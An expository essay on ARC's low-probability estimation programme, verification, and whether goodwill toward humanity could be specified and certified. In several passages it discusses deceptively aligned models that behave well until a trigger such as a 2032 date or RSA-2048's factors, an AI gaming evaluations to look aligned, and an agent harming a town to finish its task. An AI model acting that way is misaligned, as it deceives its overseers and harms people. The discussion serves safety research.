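# Stating goodwill toward humanity as a property that an explanation of an AI could certify

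## What an explanation can certify, starting with a forbidden string

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and no programmer writes down the resulting rules. The people who build a network therefore learn what it does mainly by running it and checking the output. This works well for common behaviour, but badly for behaviour that occurs once in a billion runs or only in circumstances the testers didn't think to test.

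Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, hope to replace part of this testing with mathematical explanations. Much of the work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. An explanation here is a formal account of a network's internal structure that an algorithm can use to predict the network's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. A good enough explanation would support a certificate, which is a conclusion that a stated property holds, or fails with at most a stated probability, over stated inputs.

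An explanation can certify a property only if somebody has stated that property precisely. "Wishes humanity well" is hard to state precisely, and it is unclear whether anybody could put it in a form that an explanation could certify. This section starts with "never outputs this string" because that property is easy to state, so any remaining difficulty comes from certifying it.

### The quantity to bound

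Take a language model M, which receives a text x and returns a text M(x). Fix a string that must not appear in the output; "I want to kill you" will do. Write a test C that returns 1 when the output contains the string and 0 when it does not. A programmer can write C in one line, and no two people will disagree about its result on a given output. Finally, fix a distribution D over inputs, meaning a rule for how likely each input is. D might be ten words picked at random from a dictionary, or the messages that customers send in a month. The quantity to certify is

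E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D,

the expected value of the test. Since C is always 0 or 1, this is simply the probability that M writes the string on an input from D. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this changes little. One can treat the random choices as an extra part of the input, as Jacob Hilton of ARC points out in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025). The title is ARC's name for the task of finding this number when it is too small to measure by trial.

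ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets up the same problem with a more ambitious C, a catastrophe detector that uses AI systems to classify whether an output is disastrous. The mathematics of the estimate is the same for either C.

### Sampling, proof and heuristic explanation

The usual way to estimate this probability is to run the model on inputs drawn from D and count how often the forbidden string appears. Suppose it never appears in 10,000 runs. If the true probability is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers ten million messages a day could stay within that bound and still write the string about 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion runs without the string.

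The bound also holds only for D. Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally unless its input persuades it that the year is 2032, and then behaves completely differently. Testers can put later dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model may well notice that other details do not fit. A model that hides its aims during testing is usually called "deceptively aligned". Its rate of bad outputs might be tiny on today's inputs but would be large in 2032, so a probability that looks negligible may still matter a great deal. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes, more hopefully, that a deceptively aligned model will probably misjudge now and then whether it is being tested. Its rate of catastrophe in testing should then be higher than a harmless model's, even if both rates are far too low for anyone to find an example.

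Formal proof avoids the statistical doubt because it covers every input in its range. The most direct proof runs M on all of them. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-word prompts, which is far too many to run, so a practical proof has to exploit some structure in the network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses an attempt by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, which ARC supported. They trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) to find the largest of several numbers, then constructed a range of proofs that gave lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest bound and the longest proof. The shortest proof established only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Between these extremes, shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

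ARC says the looseness arises because a proof must allow for every possible interaction between parts of the network, even those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and assume the worst about each. Mathematicians face the same obstacle when they try to prove that something lacks structure. For example, they have not proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the decimal expansion of π, although nobody seriously doubts it. ARC regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run.

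The alternative to a proof is a heuristic explanation, in which one assumes there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For π, one treats the digits as random and estimates that one tenth of them are zeros. For the small transformer, ARC produced a heuristic explanation whose estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But the conclusion can be overturned if someone finds structure that the explanation missed. A proven lower bound on accuracy can be too low to be useful but cannot be too high, whereas a heuristic estimate can be either too high or too low. A certificate based on a heuristic estimate is therefore a weaker kind of guarantee than a theorem, however small the estimate is.

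ARC proposes using surprise accounting to tell good explanations from bad ones. This method counts, in bits, the surprise of everything in an explanation that merely happened to work out, then adds the surprise that remains once one has accepted the explanation. ARC's worked example is a small logical circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases.

- With no explanation, each of the 256 results is a coin flip that came up TRUE, for a total of 256 bits.
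- Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total drops to about 107 bits.
- Comparing the two halves of the circuit gate by gate shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. "A or not A" is always true, so no surprise remains, and the whole explanation costs 23 bits.

The last of these is also a proof. ARC does not expect explanations to be proofs in general. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs as a cryptographic function does, the best available explanation may be that the output looks random.

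### Estimators and the matching sampling principle

Using structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate a small probability, as an example from ARC shows. Suppose we look inside C and find that it returns 1 only when the output meets three conditions, and the structure of M and D gives reason to think the conditions are independent. If each holds once in a million inputs, the probability that all three hold is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding such a case by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million runs, or three million in total.

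Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that the conditions are independent. If they were correlated, so that the true joint probability was 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a hundred million, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The justification for independence must therefore come from inside the model. A forbidden string needs particular care because the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. Once a model has written "I want to kill", the probability of the next word in the string is much higher than one in a million.

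ARC has in mind explanations far more complicated than three conditions, and it does not expect people to read them. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. It is meant for an algorithm, called the estimator, which takes the network's weights, an explanation and a tolerance ε, and returns an estimate. When ε is smaller, the estimate must be more accurate, and the estimator is allowed more time.

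ARC's standard for the estimator is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that explanations can always do at least as well as sampling. Roughly, the conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator that can match sampling for any weights, given a suitable explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the length of the weights. Averaging 1/ε² random runs of the network gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. To match sampling, the estimator must have a squared error no larger than this, and it may take at most a constant factor longer than those runs.

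As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, a context c, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. The explanation has to be the same for all of them, so recording one answer doesn't help. An explanation might also exist without anyone being able to find it. In a further version of the principle, an algorithm therefore tracks the training process and builds the explanation alongside the network, at a cost proportional to the cost of training. ARC would consider even a doubling of the total cost small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

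The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the network's behaviour from its structure and never generalises from examples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and an explanation suggests only that its average output is 0. If the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, a sampler estimates an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, because it counts the hundred checked cases and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator may not return 1 until it has that explanation.

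The ban makes sense for a model like the one that waits for 2032, which treats tested inputs differently from untested ones, so the tested inputs are a poor guide to the rest. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, also of ARC, extends the ban to the network's parts. One may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on a hundred samples. Winer allows an estimator to choose at random which cases to examine, but not to assume that the rest are similar.

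Matching sampling is not enough for rare events, because sampling fails on them. ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling on every network, including those with nothing to explain, will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The three conditions show how that could happen. Whether it happens in real models is an empirical question, and so far the evidence comes from much simpler models.

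### Results so far

The early results were discouraging for explanations. In 2024 Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried several methods on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. Their forbidden string was as short as possible, a single token (a word or piece of a word) chosen at random, such as "tree". The rare event was the model ranking that token as the most likely to come next. According to Hilton, each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the target probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model about a billion times.

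Their best method that used the model's internals split the final internal state of each run into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part, so n runs gave n² combinations. This beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, a black-box technique that draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Hilton's group later returned to simpler networks.

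The simpler networks were random multilayer perceptrons. A multilayer perceptron passes a list of numbers through several layers, each of which multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. "Random" means that the weights are as they would be before any training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running any inputs through it. They start with the known distribution of the inputs, a standard bell curve in every coordinate, and work out an approximate description of the distribution after each layer. They describe it using cumulants, a family of statistics that includes the means and covariances as well as measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Passing cumulants through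 a matrix is straightforward algebra. At the non-linear steps, the algorithm uses a polynomial approximation and drops the terms that matter least. Tracking more orders of cumulants reduces the error but takes more computation.

For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, Wu and colleagues prove that the method needs fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor proportional to the width of the network. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions. Their experiments used a standard non-polynomial activation function and a width of 256. The best versions needed around 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times fewer with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions began to do worse than sampling. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised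 the code.

In the test most relevant to certificates, the researchers replaced the last non-linear step with a threshold, so that the network returned 1 only when a value exceeded 3. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling does worse on such events than guessing a probability of zero. The method outperformed every other method the researchers tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. So on this class of network, an explanation-style method can estimate the probabilities of rarer events than testing can.

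However, random networks do nothing useful, and the method depends on their randomness. It works because departures from the bell curve shrink quickly at higher orders. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and the algorithm would then need advice about which ones to follow, as ARC explains in its summary of the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would update the advice at each step of training, remains to be done. This base case is also incomplete, as ARC concedes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), because the methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC invites outsiders to improve them. The contest opened with random networks eight layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*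 (2026), the depth increased to 32 on 18 June.

Trained networks remain out of reach at any size. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, set out the position in *Returning to ARC* (2026). According to a reply on ARC's behalf in the discussion below it, ARC cannot yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have already explained several of them, including one with 432 parameters, but the code is private and there is no independent check of the claim.

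Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The method needs this in practice, but he gives it less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. For someone who wants a certificate about a deployed language model, that figure is the leading proponent's own estimate of the tool's prospects.

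### Rare events on real inputs

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a year and left sceptical. In *Low Probability Estimation*, written before the 2026 results, he worries mainly about whether the method can work at all on the models people care about. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he does not see how anybody could add up their probabilities.

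ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that the general problem is at least NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to solve it exactly. It argues that exact answers are unnecessary because a catastrophic action is too complicated for an AI system to take by accident. It is therefore enough to notice any conditions under which the system would act catastrophically on purpose, and for that the estimate needs to draw only on the information that went into producing the model.

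The answer is reasonable for doomsday devices but much weaker for a forbidden string. A model could produce five ordinary words by accident, and a certificate has to cover accidental outputs as well as intended ones. This makes the forbidden string one of the harder properties to estimate, even though it is the easiest to state.

Matolcsi's other objection concerns the inputs. Suppose an explanation shows that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and suppose that each property appeared in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, a prompt would have all three with probability (2/10,000)³, or about 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be inclined to write untrue ones, and the real probability could then be many orders of magnitude higher. This correlation comes from how people write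 prompts and may not be represented in the model's weights, in which case analysing the model would not reveal it.

According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimate need only be as well informed as the model itself. He thinks this standard is reasonable for catching a scheming model but of little help in predicting how often an ordinary model will misbehave. He also admits that after a year of trying, he could not explain what the phrase "what the model knows" was supposed to mean.

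Winer offers a more developed answer, though he speaks only for himself and does not address Matolcsi's example. We can learn how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice only by counting. Winer accepts this because nature's parameters were not optimised to deceive anyone, whereas the model's weights were trained to look good to people, which may have produced a model that fools them. He therefore learns the input distribution from samples but keeps the analysis of the model strictly mechanistic. In the simplest case, he uses the samples to fit the mean of a bell curve, then computes the model's average behaviour over that curve.

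This seems right for features of the inputs that are common enough to measure. It is less clear that it works for the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompt, since seeing each property twice is almost no evidence of how often all three occur together. A model fitted to the inputs would give an estimate, but the certificate would then be only as reliable as that model is for extremely rare inputs. Winer admits that ARC has spent very little time on these questions.

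Christiano himself describes an even harder case, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factorised, and then strikes. Testers cannot produce that input, and any distribution they can sample from gives it practically no weight. ARC agrees that D would have to include distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton suggests that one might describe such a D indirectly, for instance as all the inputs that a given scrambling function turns into a long row of zeros, and let the estimator reason about the description. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out solution when he wrote, and the 2026 results, which use only bell-curve inputs, do not provide one.

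He is more hopeful about using the estimate only as a number to reduce during training, without trusting it as a probability. That might well make models safer, but it would not produce a certificate, which has to state a probability that people can rely on.

### The string and its purpose

Suppose all of this gets solved, and a company obtains a certificate that its model writes "I want to kill you" with probability at most 10⁻¹² on the messages its customers send. Presumably the company wanted to prevent customers from receiving threats. But a model can threaten someone with "You won't live to see Friday", or say the same thing in Portuguese, or write "k1ll". None of these contains the string, so the certificate would be true however often the model wrote them. Adding these three to the test would still leave other paraphrases undetected. The test can also flag harmless responses, such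 as a translation of a thriller or help with reporting a threatening letter to the police.

Training the model to lower the estimate makes the mismatch worse. Changing the model's wording lowers the estimate just as surely as changing its disposition, and is very likely the smaller adjustment.

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification (the precise statement of what it is supposed to do), from validation, which means checking that the specification is the right one. Sampling, proof and heuristic explanation are all methods of verification. They differ greatly in how low a probability they can establish and how much one should trust the result, but none of them checks whether the specification is right. Even a flawless proof that the forbidden string never appears would not rule out paraphrases of it, and neither would 10,000 runs without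 the string.

ARC's researchers make the same division. Hilton says that even a complete solution to the estimation problem would leave open how to define the catastrophe. ARC chose to prioritise estimation because it thought failure was more likely to come from lacking a workable method than from lacking a specification worth estimating. It has only sketched a plan for strengthening an imperfect catastrophe detector, by checking whether an output looked harmless for the usual reasons. Winer wrote in 2026 that the most neglected part of ARC's programme is choosing what to align an AI to. He wants a mathematically well-defined function, however slow and impractical, that scores the goodness of a model's outputs or of the resulting state of the world.

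No estimator can check that such a function is the right one. A person has to compare it with its purpose, which people state in ordinary language. This comparison is quick for a forbidden string meant to catch threats, because everyone knows what a threat is and can think of one that doesn't contain the string. People would have to agree on what goodwill means before they could make the same comparison for it.

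## What goodwill is and what kind of property that makes it

"Goodwill" is the usual translation of *eunoia*, a word Aristotle uses to explain friendship in *The Nicomachean Ethics*. We wish a friend good things for the friend's own sake. Nobody wishes wine well in this sense, because a person who hopes the wine will keep only wants to drink it. When someone wishes another person well for that person's sake, but the other person doesn't return the wish, Aristotle calls it goodwill rather than friendship. People can have goodwill towards strangers they have never seen, so the concept allows an agent to have it towards humanity as a whole.

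The wine example also applies to AI. A system might keep people healthy and well fed because it needs them to maintain its power stations. It might treat them very well while it needed them, but it would have no more goodwill toward them than a collector has toward his wine.

In other respects Aristotle's goodwill is weaker than what people want from an AI system. Spectators can suddenly feel it for a competitor, but they would take no trouble to help him, so Aristotle calls it "inactive friendship". He also thinks it arises when the well-wisher sees some excellence in the other person, such as courage. Goodwill toward humanity has to include people in whom nobody has noticed anything admirable. A definition for AI should therefore keep the phrase "for their own sake", drop the condition about excellence, and add a disposition to act.

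The philosopher Philip Pettit gives an account of such dispositions in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), which he summarises and defends against critics in *Restating the claims*. He pairs each of several familiar goods with a "thin" benefit: love with care, honesty with truth-telling, respect with restraint. Someone who loves you must provide care, and must also be disposed to provide it if circumstances were different, for example if you lost your job or turned out to have a name they disliked. Pettit includes only circumstances in which you still need care, no weightier consideration overrides that need, and the person is able to act, so someone who is too ill to help can still love you.

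Within that range, Pettit gives improbable circumstances the same importance as probable ones. He explains this by comparing the danger from a virus with the danger from another person's free choice. We want a vaccine to lower the probability of harm from a virus, but we want security against other people's choices, which is why people value the protection of the law even when their neighbours mean them no harm. A friend who would desert you in one unlikely situation leaves you dependent on that situation not arising.

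This does not fit well with a certificate that bounds the average E[C(M(x))], in which a very rare circumstance has practically no weight. A certificate closer to Pettit's idea would bound the failure rate separately for every relevant circumstance k:

P(failure | k) ≤ ε, for every k in the range.

This demands much more, and somebody has to say which circumstances belong to the range.

With Pettit's conditions added to Aristotle's idea, an agent has goodwill towards some people if it wants their good for their own sake and is disposed to act on this whenever their good is at stake, unless it has a weightier reason not to or is unable to. Pettit also requires that people actually receive the care, because he is analysing the good that a loving person gives. The definition of goodwill requires only the wish and the disposition, so an agent can still have goodwill when something prevents its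 care from reaching them.

### Five cases

A person can have goodwill and still cause harm. A doctor who wants a patient to get well might prescribe the best available drug, and the patient might die from an allergy that nobody could have known about. Benefits can also occur without goodwill, as when rain helps a farmer's crops. A certificate of goodwill would therefore not assure users of good results, and they would need separate evidence of competence. But some failures do count against goodwill. Someone who wants another person's good has a reason to find out whether their help is working, so a doctor who never asks how patients are doing gives us grounds to doubt the doctor's goodwill as well as their skill.

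An agent that is kind only while kindness benefits it does not meet the definition of goodwill, even while it is being kind. According to Aristotle, a person who wants others to prosper because he hopes to profit from them has goodwill towards himself. Pettit adds that a disposition remains even when there is no opportunity to act on it. A gold-digger, for example, is still a gold-digger after the rich partner has lost the money. Christiano describes an AI version in *Returning to ARC*. An AI that wanted above all to be used as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Its record could be perfect, and training would reward it for that.

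A harder case is a guardian who overrides people for their own good, such as by locking up their cigarettes. The guardian wants what is good for them for their own sake and makes some sacrifices for it, so the definition doesn't exclude this case. Pettit would say that the guardian offers care without respect, since respect means leaving people room to choose, whatever they turn out to prefer. Political philosophers have a related worry about benevolent rulers. Liggett (2013), discussing Pettit's politics, notes that a benevolent authoritarian could leave people entirely alone, so people could have such a ruler and still be free in the sense of not being interfered with. They would not be free in Pettit's sense, because the ruler could change his mind and interfere at any time.

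Goodwill alone seems to permit some paternalism, even if self-direction is part of people's good. A guardian who accepts that it is can still weigh self-direction against health and decide that health matters more on this occasion. Respect in Pettit's sense removes that option. Dorothea Gädeke, one of his critics, goes further and argues that respect has priority over the other goods. It seems clearer to treat respect as a second property that people may also want to certify.

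The guardian also shows that goodwill differs from obedience, since his concern for people leads him to ignore their instructions. A system can also be obedient without having goodwill. If it does whatever its user asks, it will help a poisoner as readily as a nurse.

Suppose instead that an agent has a task and no interest in people either way. It drains a reservoir to cool its computers, and a town loses its water. The agent bore the town no malice and would have used another source if one had been cheaper. Christiano thinks present AI systems are similar, in that they are obsessively focused on their short-term goal and would take over only if this helped with the immediate task. Ruling out malice would exclude very little of this danger. Ruling out harm would exclude more, but it would not establish goodwill, since a computer that is switched off is also harmless.

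The last case has two programs that give the same output for every possible input. The first works out what would help the user and gives that answer. The second works out which answer would get the highest score from its developers, who happen to give the highest scores to the most helpful answers. In a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Paul Hurley explains how Pettit treats a human version, in which an opportunist and an honest person both tell you the truth. They perform the same act but different actions, because the opportunist would have lied if lying had been to their advantage. That explanation depends on a difference in what the two people would do, and the two programs don't differ in this way, at least while their weights stay the same.

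Philosophers disagree about whether caring is just a sufficiently reliable disposition. Hurley imagines a stranger conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him in every circumstance. Hurley might value the favour, but he would not think he had gained a friend. Ferguson (2018) also objects to Pettit's approach, and holds that an act is an act of love only if the right reasons motivate it. The definition above also requires more than a reliable disposition, because "for their own sake" is a condition on reasons. On that reading, at most the first program has goodwill.

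Knowing why each program behaves as it does is useful mainly for predicting cases that the certificate leaves out. Real certificates cover only some inputs, and developers often retrain their models. If the developers began to give the highest scores to flattery, the second program would flatter and the first would not. Users could ignore the difference between the programs if a certificate covered every input and nobody ever altered the weights.

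### Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

Computer scientists developed their own classification of properties for proving that programs work. In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ = s₀s₁s₂…, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property P is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to P.

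P is a safety property if every violation becomes irreparable at some identifiable moment. In symbols, if a run σ is not in P, then σ has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β. "Never outputs this string" is a safety property, because once the program outputs the string, nothing it does later can remove it from the run. "Never kills a person to finish a task" has the same form.

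P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β with αβ in P. An example is "every person who asks for help eventually gets an answer". However long somebody has been waiting, the answer might still come, so a tester who watches for a year cannot show that the program has violated the property. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, whereas to prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever.

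Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P of this kind is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes the smallest safety property that contains P, which excludes every run that goes irreparably wrong at some moment. A liveness property then excludes exactly the other runs that violate P. For example, "the program finishes with the right answer" combines "it never finishes with a wrong answer" and "it finishes".

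The harmless side of goodwill is a safety property, and so is much of the helpful side, because most help that people need has a deadline, if only the length of a human life. Goodwill towards a person in a burning house, for example, requires help before the roof comes down. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, a requirement that a good thing happen by a deadline is a safety property, since nothing later in the run can make up for missing it. Liveness covers open-ended aims, such as continuing to look for ways to improve people's lives, but a program could satisfy a pure liveness condition while putting off the good thing for longer than humanity survives. Alpern and Schneider admit that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. In their examples, a good thing is a program reaching its final instruction. Their classification concerns the form of a requirement and does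 not define what is good for people.

Some requirements apply to a system's whole set of runs rather than to each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of the system's runs is a member. One example is noninterference, a security policy under which the actions of users with secret clearance must make no difference to what ordinary users see. A single run cannot show whether a system meets this policy, because one must also know whether the system has a matching run in which the secret commands are missing and ordinary users see the same things. Another example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*,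 lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the subjects that need hyperproperties.

The certificates in ARC's programme already have this form. "The model writes the string with probability at most 10⁻¹²" is a statement about all the runs together, like the statement about mean response time, whereas "the model never writes the string" is a safety property.

Part of Pettit's demand that care should hold up under different circumstances is simpler than a hyperproperty. If one can tell from a single run whether the agent helped a person in need, then "it helps in every circumstance" only requires every run to pass the same test. One has to compare runs when the requirement concerns what the help depends on. To exclude an agent that is kind only to people who are useful to it, one can require that for every run in which it helps a useful person, it gives the same help in a run that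 differs only in that the person is useless to it. To exclude an agent that behaves well only under observation, one compares runs with and without an observer. A well-wisher's help should also vary with some things, such as whether the person still needs it, and the requirement that help stop when the need does is also about pairs of runs.

Modifying a certified system can break a hyperproperty even if the change only removes some of the system's possible runs. Such a change can never break a safety or liveness property, because the remaining runs still pass. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. It satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must be the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit violates the policy, although each of its runs was a possible run of the original system.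 Similarly, suppose an AI shopping assistant might recommend any of three products, whoever is paying for advertising. If its owner restricts it to whichever of the three the current advertiser sells, its recommendations will depend on the advertiser, even though it could have made each of them before.

If a state records only inputs and outputs, the two programs with identical outputs have the same set of runs, so every property and hyperproperty that holds for one holds for the other. The phrase "for their own sake" then falls under none of the three headings. Clarkson and Schneider leave the contents of a state open, so a state could also include everything that happens inside the network. The programs would then have different runs, and a hyperproperty could separate them. Hurley's worry about the conditioned stranger might even require the run to begin with training, so that it includes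 how the disposition came about. Richer states make it possible to express the distinction, but they do not specify which internal events amount to wanting a person's good, and finding such a trait inside a model is a separate research problem.

### Choices a specification has to make

Anyone specifying goodwill for an estimator would have to settle several questions that the everyday word leaves open. One is who counts as humanity. A chatbot's advice to its user may also affect the user's family, and a system that helps plan a dam affects people who are not yet born. Another is whether goodwill is directed at each person or at the total. Hurley points out that an honest person in Pettit's sense will not lie to you to increase the amount of truth-telling in the world. An agent with goodwill towards the total might well sacrifice one person's interests for a larger gain to others, while an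 agent with goodwill towards each person would at least need a special reason to do so. The clause about weightier reasons would have to spell out which reasons are good enough.

A specification of goodwill also has to say what people's good is. Aristotle observes that a person loves what seems good to him, which may differ from what is good for him. He could set the difference aside because it did not affect his argument, but it matters in the case of the guardian who locks up the cigarettes. If the specification measures people's good by what they say they want, it will reward a system that gives an addict another dose. Any other measure requires a theory of what is good for people, and gives the system a reason to overrule those who disagree with the theory. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can reduce such evaluative concepts to rules at all.

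The period a certificate covers is easier to overlook. It might be a single conversation, the working life of a model or the next thousand years, and the same action can look kind over one period and cruel over another. Dental treatment, for example, may hurt at the time but prevent worse pain later. How long the disposition itself must last is a separate question. Pettit says that a disposition may secure a benefit in all the circumstances possible now without being very stable over time. A model could therefore be correctly certified as having goodwill today and lose it after the next round of training.

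The specification must also say whether reasons matter. A purely behavioural version could ignore the difference between the two programs and describe only outputs and their effects. A version that includes reasons is closer to the ordinary meaning of "goodwill" but requires an account of the model's internal workings. People who want protection might sensibly choose the behavioural version if they could certify it over a wide enough range of circumstances. They should then say that they have certified reliably beneficial behaviour, which is less than goodwill.

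### The argument from undecidability

Several authors argue that mathematics rules out verification, however careful the specification. They rely on a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always tell correctly whether it has the property. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to whether an AI system would harm people.

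*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form of the argument. It assumes a perfect "judge", a program J(i, o) that returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 otherwise. It then considers a verifier that decides whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies J on every input. If such a verifier existed, somebody could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The verifier would be wrong about that model, so no verifier can be right about every model.

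The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to goodwill. It would work equally well if J were the one-line test that looks for "I want to kill you". We can also show this without the verifier. Given any program and input, we can build a new program that runs the old one on that input, discards its output, and then prints the forbidden string. The new program prints the string exactly if the old one finishes. An algorithm that could check arbitrary programs for the string could therefore also decide whether arbitrary programs finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to equally modest requirements, such as that an agent uses only approved software interfaces or stays within its refund limit. If undecidability ruled out certifying goodwill, it would also rule out certifying that an agent stays within its refund limit.

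It shows neither, because Rice's theorem is about a method that works for every possible program. A developer has one network, usually a standard feed-forward one, which, as Melo and colleagues point out, performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, a check of all 2ᴸ inputs is certain to finish, so the question is decidable, though the check is far too slow to be practical for any realistic L. Melo and colleagues regard this as the encouraging half of their work, and the version in *Scientific Reports* is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

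They also describe a way to avoid verification, which is to run J on every output before releasing it and replace any output that fails with a harmless default that J is known to accept. The combined system satisfies J by construction. This filter takes a few lines of code if J only checks for a forbidden string, but for goodwill the whole difficulty is in writing J, as they acknowledge. Even then, the filter would not give the model goodwill, because it would block some of the model's outputs without changing the model's reasons.

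Agents are a harder case because they run a network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps. A real computer has finite memory and so only finitely many states, but they rightly consider this little help, since one megabit of memory already allows 2^1,000,000 states.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping recent version of the argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed finite system. His first theorem is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds across finite hardware configurations of every size. His second is that when a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that lasting certificates are available only for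 systems that no longer change what they compute.

Both theorems assume that size is unlimited. If a developer sets a maximum, there are finitely many configurations, and exhaustive search applies again. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the result about rewriting is Rice's theorem applied one level up. It therefore doesn't apply to bounded networks either. His model assumes that the successor can be computed from the current system, so a developer could compute it and check it before running it. Someone would have to do this for every change, which is a serious practical burden for a system that changes quickly, but the theorem does not rule it out.

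Verification can still be computationally hard for bounded networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that deciding whether a feed-forward network meets a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard, like ARC's estimation problem. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions. These results describe worst cases, and the paper accepts that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify. The hardness results give no reason to think that verification would be easier for strings than for goodwill.

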